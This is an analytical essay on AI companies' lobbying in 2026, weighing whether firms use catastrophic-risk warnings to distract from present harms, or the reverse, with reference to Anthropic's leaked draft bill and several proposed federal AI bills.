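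On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found the draft weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would have required outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's would have let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

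Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. The court would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from letting the model go ahead. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, and prevented states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, but it would have left state child safety laws in place. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it already was.

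Hashim credited the draft with good provisions on security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

The whole draft bill is about catastrophic risk, so it offered a substitute remedy rather than a substitute issue. That remedy was possibly harmful, if the state powers it removed were worth more than the federal ones it created. Because the draft was leaked, it also gives a rare view of what a frontier developer asks for in private. Anthropic asked for milder measures than its public warnings would suggest, but they were on the same subject.

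Anthropic may have had an honest reason to want courts involved. The Trump administration had already singled the company out, and Hashim thinks the draft reflects fear of what a hostile government could do with the power to block models. Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and also that a particular president would use safety powers to punish a company he dislikes. That fear would explain the role for the courts, but not why evaluators should certify themselves.

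OpenAI's record is also mixed on whether states should regulate AI. By September 2026 it had asked California for a tougher law and Congress for mandatory federal rules. Lehane described the industry's work in the states as "reverse federalism", while super PACs that Brockman helped to fund campaigned to override state laws. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) argued that these positions are consistent if the company wants to help write the rules, wherever that happens. This explanation fits most of what OpenAI has done since 2023, including its opposition to SB 1047 and its rival ballot measure on child safety. It would also mean that OpenAI has actively helped to put catastrophic risk on the agenda, on terms it could accept.

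By early December the companies had more definite proposals to support. Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsor | How it would control advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent evaluations; no binding federal safety standards |
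| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | A licence, with government approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the chief executives said they wanted. Amodei, Altman and Musk had endorsed pacing in general terms in September, and the Act would give a government agency the power to enforce it. The government could require a developer to set and keep to limits on the growth of its models' capabilities, and to maintain a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

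MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act were only days old, so the companies had had little time to take a position on either. Supporting either bill would also be riskier for them than calling for regulation had been in September. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, which made a strong bill more likely to advance, although the president could still veto it. A developer that lobbied for the SAFE AI Act's limits would therefore risk real restrictions on its own business. If it instead praised the bill's aims and then worked to replace the blocking power with a court petition, it would again be offering a substitute remedy.

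## The opposite charge: catastrophic risk as the distraction

In September 2026, calls for a slowdown persuaded many of the industry's critics that its chief executives were changing the subject. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), published two days after Amodei's essay, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres had spread across party lines and bans on AI in classrooms had begun.

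On this view, present harms are the target issue and catastrophic AI risk is the substitute. Catastrophic risk passes the rough test for a substitute issue, because a law that stopped every AI-designed pathogen would do nothing about a data centre's waste water.

The charge goes back at least to June 2023, when Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, dismissed debates about human extinction as a waste of time (Mollman 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*). The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made the academic case soon afterwards in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*.

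Critics attribute up to three motives to the firms: advertising how powerful their products are, drawing attention away from present harms, and winning rules that shut out competitors. A single passage in The Nation included all three without distinguishing them. The distinction matters because these motives would lead a firm to treat binding rules quite differently.

### Whether the fear is sincere

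Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people outside the industry are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, began campaigning about the danger without having worked for a large AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million.

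Researchers who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true proportion who worry could be lower. But it would be hard to explain why people risk so much money to express this fear if companies had invented it.

Alexander also shows that some company leaders worried about AI risk before they ran AI companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped rival organisations could learn to cooperate. He proposed something similar nine years later.

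This evidence counts strongly against the idea that Amodei made up his fears to help Anthropic. It counts much less against Lennard's argument, which she says holds whatever the executives believe. A sincere warning can still be convenient, just as the Harvard nutritionists' views on fat may have been both sincere and convenient for the sugar industry.

A firm may also contain people with different motives. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of Page Hedley, a policy adviser who suggested to OpenAI's executives in 2017 that AI labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

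### Advertising a product's power

Critics call this "criti-hype", which Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* similarly says that "the paranoia is the marketing." According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the pitch to investors is that a machine powerful enough to kill everyone deserves an enormous share of society's resources.

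Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found no evidence that warnings about existential risk had caused investment in AI (*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025). Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, while public alarm about extinction was growing. But ChatGPT gave some people reason to invest in AI and others reason to worry about it, so funding and alarm could have risen together without either causing the other.

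The financial news of September 2026 doesn't fit the advertising motive well. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the alarm. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year "given everything happening with safety". But a few days of falling share prices are weak evidence, since a reputation for power might benefit AI companies over years.

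Companies' private statements to investors and customers would be better evidence. If their sales staff bring up extinction to close deals, the critics are right about the advertising, but if they avoid the subject or play it down, the warnings are probably bad for business.

### Drawing attention from present harms

AlgorithmWatch contrasts AI firms with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. It argues that AI executives instead point to larger harms that haven't happened yet. Even the nuclear industry always played down its potential for catastrophe.

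Its main example is the EU's AI Act. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating rules on problems such as discrimination, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated warnings that AI could cause extinction and, seconds later, praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. AlgorithmWatch doubts that executives planned this at a secret meeting. It thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

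*AI Safety* (2024) found a related change in the text of the Act. In the 2021 draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people. By December 2023 the wording was more about the AI, a change the paper attributes partly to enthusiasm for AI safety.

Bender suggested in a CNN report carried by KTVZ that science fiction scenarios could help companies "get away with the data theft and exploitative practices for longer". She meant training models on other people's work and paying workers abroad very little to sort through disturbing material.

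The European example has another explanation. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the Commission had written its draft, and legislators had to decide what to do about general-purpose models. The final Act placed new duties on those models' developers, so if companies were trying to distract legislators from regulating them, it worked poorly. The effort to weaken the Act can also be explained without distraction, because Mistral and three governments lobbied openly against those duties.

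Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into premises. The first four are that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, gives more influence to executives who favour self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads to legislation aimed at future AI. The last is that these effects would distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

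They found limited evidence that companies kept steering discussion towards the future. Google's chief executive had called his company's biased AI images "unacceptable", and whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using contracts to stop staff from warning regulators about safety. A company trying to spread alarm would have little reason to do that. They also pointed out that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, but accepted that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer might remove biased material from its training data to reduce discrimination, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

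Some of their evidence is out of date, because by September 2026 several chief executives were framing public discussion around future risks and Newsom had signed a law on catastrophic risk. The reconstruction also makes the critics' argument harder to defend than necessary, since any one of the four effects could distract people without the others. One of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.

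Evidence on attention is more damaging to the charge. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms. Two months after the executives' warnings, voters opposed the industry in nearly all the local ballot measures on data centres, so if the warnings were meant to distract people from that issue, they failed. The critics have a stronger case about news coverage, because a newspaper has limited space.

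Some politicians combine the two issues. Senator Bernie Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* has a list that starts with jobs, equality and democracy and ends with extinction. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also proposed a ban on building AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. Lennard thinks fear of extinction helps people ignore data centres, but their bill used that fear as a reason for the ban.

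Many early critics also assumed that catastrophic risk was imaginary because AI would soon stop improving. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman says they were right about biased training data and energy use but wrong about progress. The distraction charge doesn't depend on that assumption, because a real danger can draw attention away from other real dangers. But if catastrophe is a serious possibility, time spent on it isn't wasted, and critics have to show that legislators are spending too much time on it.

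### Rules that shut out competitors

In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that many large companies would find it convenient not to compete with open-source language models (Fortune, 2023). The idea appeals to people with very different politics. Common Dreams' *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues from the left that fear helps companies win favourable regulation. Reason, a libertarian magazine, claims in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is concentrating the industry in fewer hands. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

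Wimbish and Dayen suspect the leading firms of wanting a cartel. OpenAI and Anthropic both spend investors' money very quickly, and neither can easily stop while the other continues. Suppose two firms each spend $40 billion a year on a race that leaves their market shares unchanged. If both agree to spend $25 billion instead, each saves $15 billion without falling behind. Antitrust law normally forbids such agreements between competitors, but the government might allow one in response to a safety emergency. Wimbish and Dayen point to Amodei's suggestion that the biggest firms coordinate, and to signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body. They would prefer that the government use existing laws, as would Andreessen Horowitz, though for different reasons.

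An agreement to slow down could save these firms money and also make AI less dangerous, so the savings don't show that safety is an excuse. Who would enforce the agreement matters more. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work. The proposals did include giving outside evaluators lasting access to models, much like an employee's, which a cartel would not need.

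A firm that wanted to exclude competitors would support rules that cost them more than they cost the firm. SB 1047's cost threshold would have exempted most startups, but Meta saw the bill as a threat to open models, so a developer of closed models that wanted to hold back open ones had a reason to support it. OpenAI, which develops closed models, opposed the bill. Anthropic's cautious support fits this motive better, but the law would have applied to Anthropic too.

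Critics can also make the charge impossible to disprove. The Nation cites Altman's threat to pull OpenAI out of the EU over regulation as a reason to doubt that he thinks AI is dangerous. It then describes his proposal to restrict AI development to firms that can afford to invest in safety as a way to protect established companies. Both interpretations could be right, since a company may want rules it helped to design and resist ones it didn't. But if critics treat opposition to regulation as evidence that the fear is fake and support for it as evidence of greed, no position on regulation could count in a company's favour.

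### Safety work in place of legislation

Technical safety work can also influence what governments regulate. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways this happens. A technology can help a company avoid an existing law, as when a developer trains a model on computer-generated data and argues that privacy law doesn't apply because the data doesn't describe real people. It can also influence future laws, and the paper's main example is testing models for dangerous abilities.

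Developers' voluntary commitments rely on these tests. A company promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. According to Yew and Judge, companies present the tests as rigorous, which makes the promises look sufficient. They also call the science of testing "nascent", which gives governments a reason to wait. Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, which makes the voluntary system more credible. OpenAI told federal officials in 2023 that they should help the science mature. Anthropic told California in 2024 that the science's immaturity was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

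Both descriptions of testing can be accurate, because a test might be good enough to justify precautions but too crude to write into law. Yew and Judge don't claim that these technologies fail to protect people. Their evidence is about how companies can use safety work, and it doesn't establish why companies do that work. Anthropic, for instance, later gave SB 1047 cautious support and backed SB 53.

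Voluntary testing is a substitute remedy for catastrophic AI risk, so the people who lose out include those who want strong laws against catastrophe. Yew and Judge's argument differs from Lennard's in this respect.

*The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) fits neither charge neatly. Geoff Mulgan, a former government strategist under Tony Blair, argues that AI leaders have to say their technology will transform the world to raise money, but if it will, people may ask why private companies should be in charge of it. He argues that the leaders respond by talking constantly about risk while preventing governments from building institutions to deal with it. They set up ethics centres and fund safety research, "nearly always as an alternative to government legislation". Mulgan thinks this occupies talented people who might otherwise work on enforceable rules, and that the talk of risk diverts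 politicians from facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright.

Tegmark complained that catastrophic risk was disappearing from discussion, whereas Lennard complains that it takes up too much of it. In Mulgan's account, everyone discusses the risk, but governments regulate neither it nor present harms. In Cobb and Elder's terms, the risk is on the systemic agenda but not the institutional one.

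Mulgan adds that some tech leaders propose radical policies, such as a universal basic income, because they are confident that no government will adopt them. That would be the same tactic as ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax, if the lobbyist described that support accurately. But Mulgan has no recording or internal document, and he infers the firms' purpose mainly from how little governments have done. The British government created one of his main examples, the AI Security Institute, and he calls its testing of models important.

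The AI Now Institute describes events in 2024 that fit his account better. In August the US government signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety testing, which the institute saw as a sign that industry expertise was leading regulation. Much of the industry also fought SB 1047, which the institute considered a narrow bill.

The firms Mulgan describes would be taking a risk, because legislators may act on warnings of catastrophe. After the warnings of September 2026, one House Democrat said Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). By December there were three serious bills.

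### The same standard for both charges

Companies and politicians who oppose rules on catastrophic risk also use the distraction charge. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, urged people to ignore "speculative future risks" and attend to current problems such as detecting AI-generated content. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* suggests that Meta cared about neither ethics nor safety and benefited when campaigners fought each other, though it gives no evidence of Meta's purpose. Clegg's advice is what we would expect if Meta were using present harms as a substitute issue. Lennard could still be right, but her argument can serve companies she would like to see regulated.

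The tobacco cases had an internal document that stated the purpose, but neither of these charges does. Both rely on suspicious timing, which is weak evidence for either one. Coxon's resignation and a summer of hacking incidents are enough to explain why chief executives warned of catastrophe in September, and a lawsuit and a rival ballot measure are enough to explain OpenAI's interest in child safety.

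The firms' conduct on binding rules is more informative, because the motives lead to different positions.

| What the firm wants | Rules on catastrophic risk | Rules on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| To keep catastrophic risk off the agenda | Resists them | Supports cheap ones |
| To advertise its products' power | Prefers warnings to laws | Could take any position |
| To draw attention from present harms | Accepts mild ones | Resists them |
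| To shut out competitors | Supports those that cost rivals more | Supports those that cost rivals more |
| To avoid regulation in general | Resists them | Resists them |

The record contains examples for both sides. OpenAI backed a bill on labelling AI content while opposing SB 1047, as a firm trying to avoid rules on catastrophic risk might do. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter of the EU's code would also be consistent with trying to avoid rules on present harms. Anthropic's leaked draft bill counts against Lennard's charge, because it would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk and left state child safety laws in place. Much of the industry's other lobbying fits the last row and can be explained without a theory of distraction.

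Both charges could therefore be true of different firms, or of one firm at different times. A company might prefer to discuss extinction while courts are considering copyright, and deepfakes while a legislature is considering liability for catastrophe. It could hardly do both with the same committee at once. In the earlier example of ten hearing days, adding 50 points of salience to each issue would take time from everything else, and neither would replace the other.

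The charges would be easier to tell apart if a legislature were close to passing both a strong bill on catastrophic risk and a strong bill on present harms. A firm that used catastrophic risk as a distraction would fight harder against the bill on present harms, and vice versa. Researchers would have to choose bills that cost the firm about the same, since any company fights harder against the more expensive one. They could then check whether the firm's public statements focused on the issue it was willing to see regulated.
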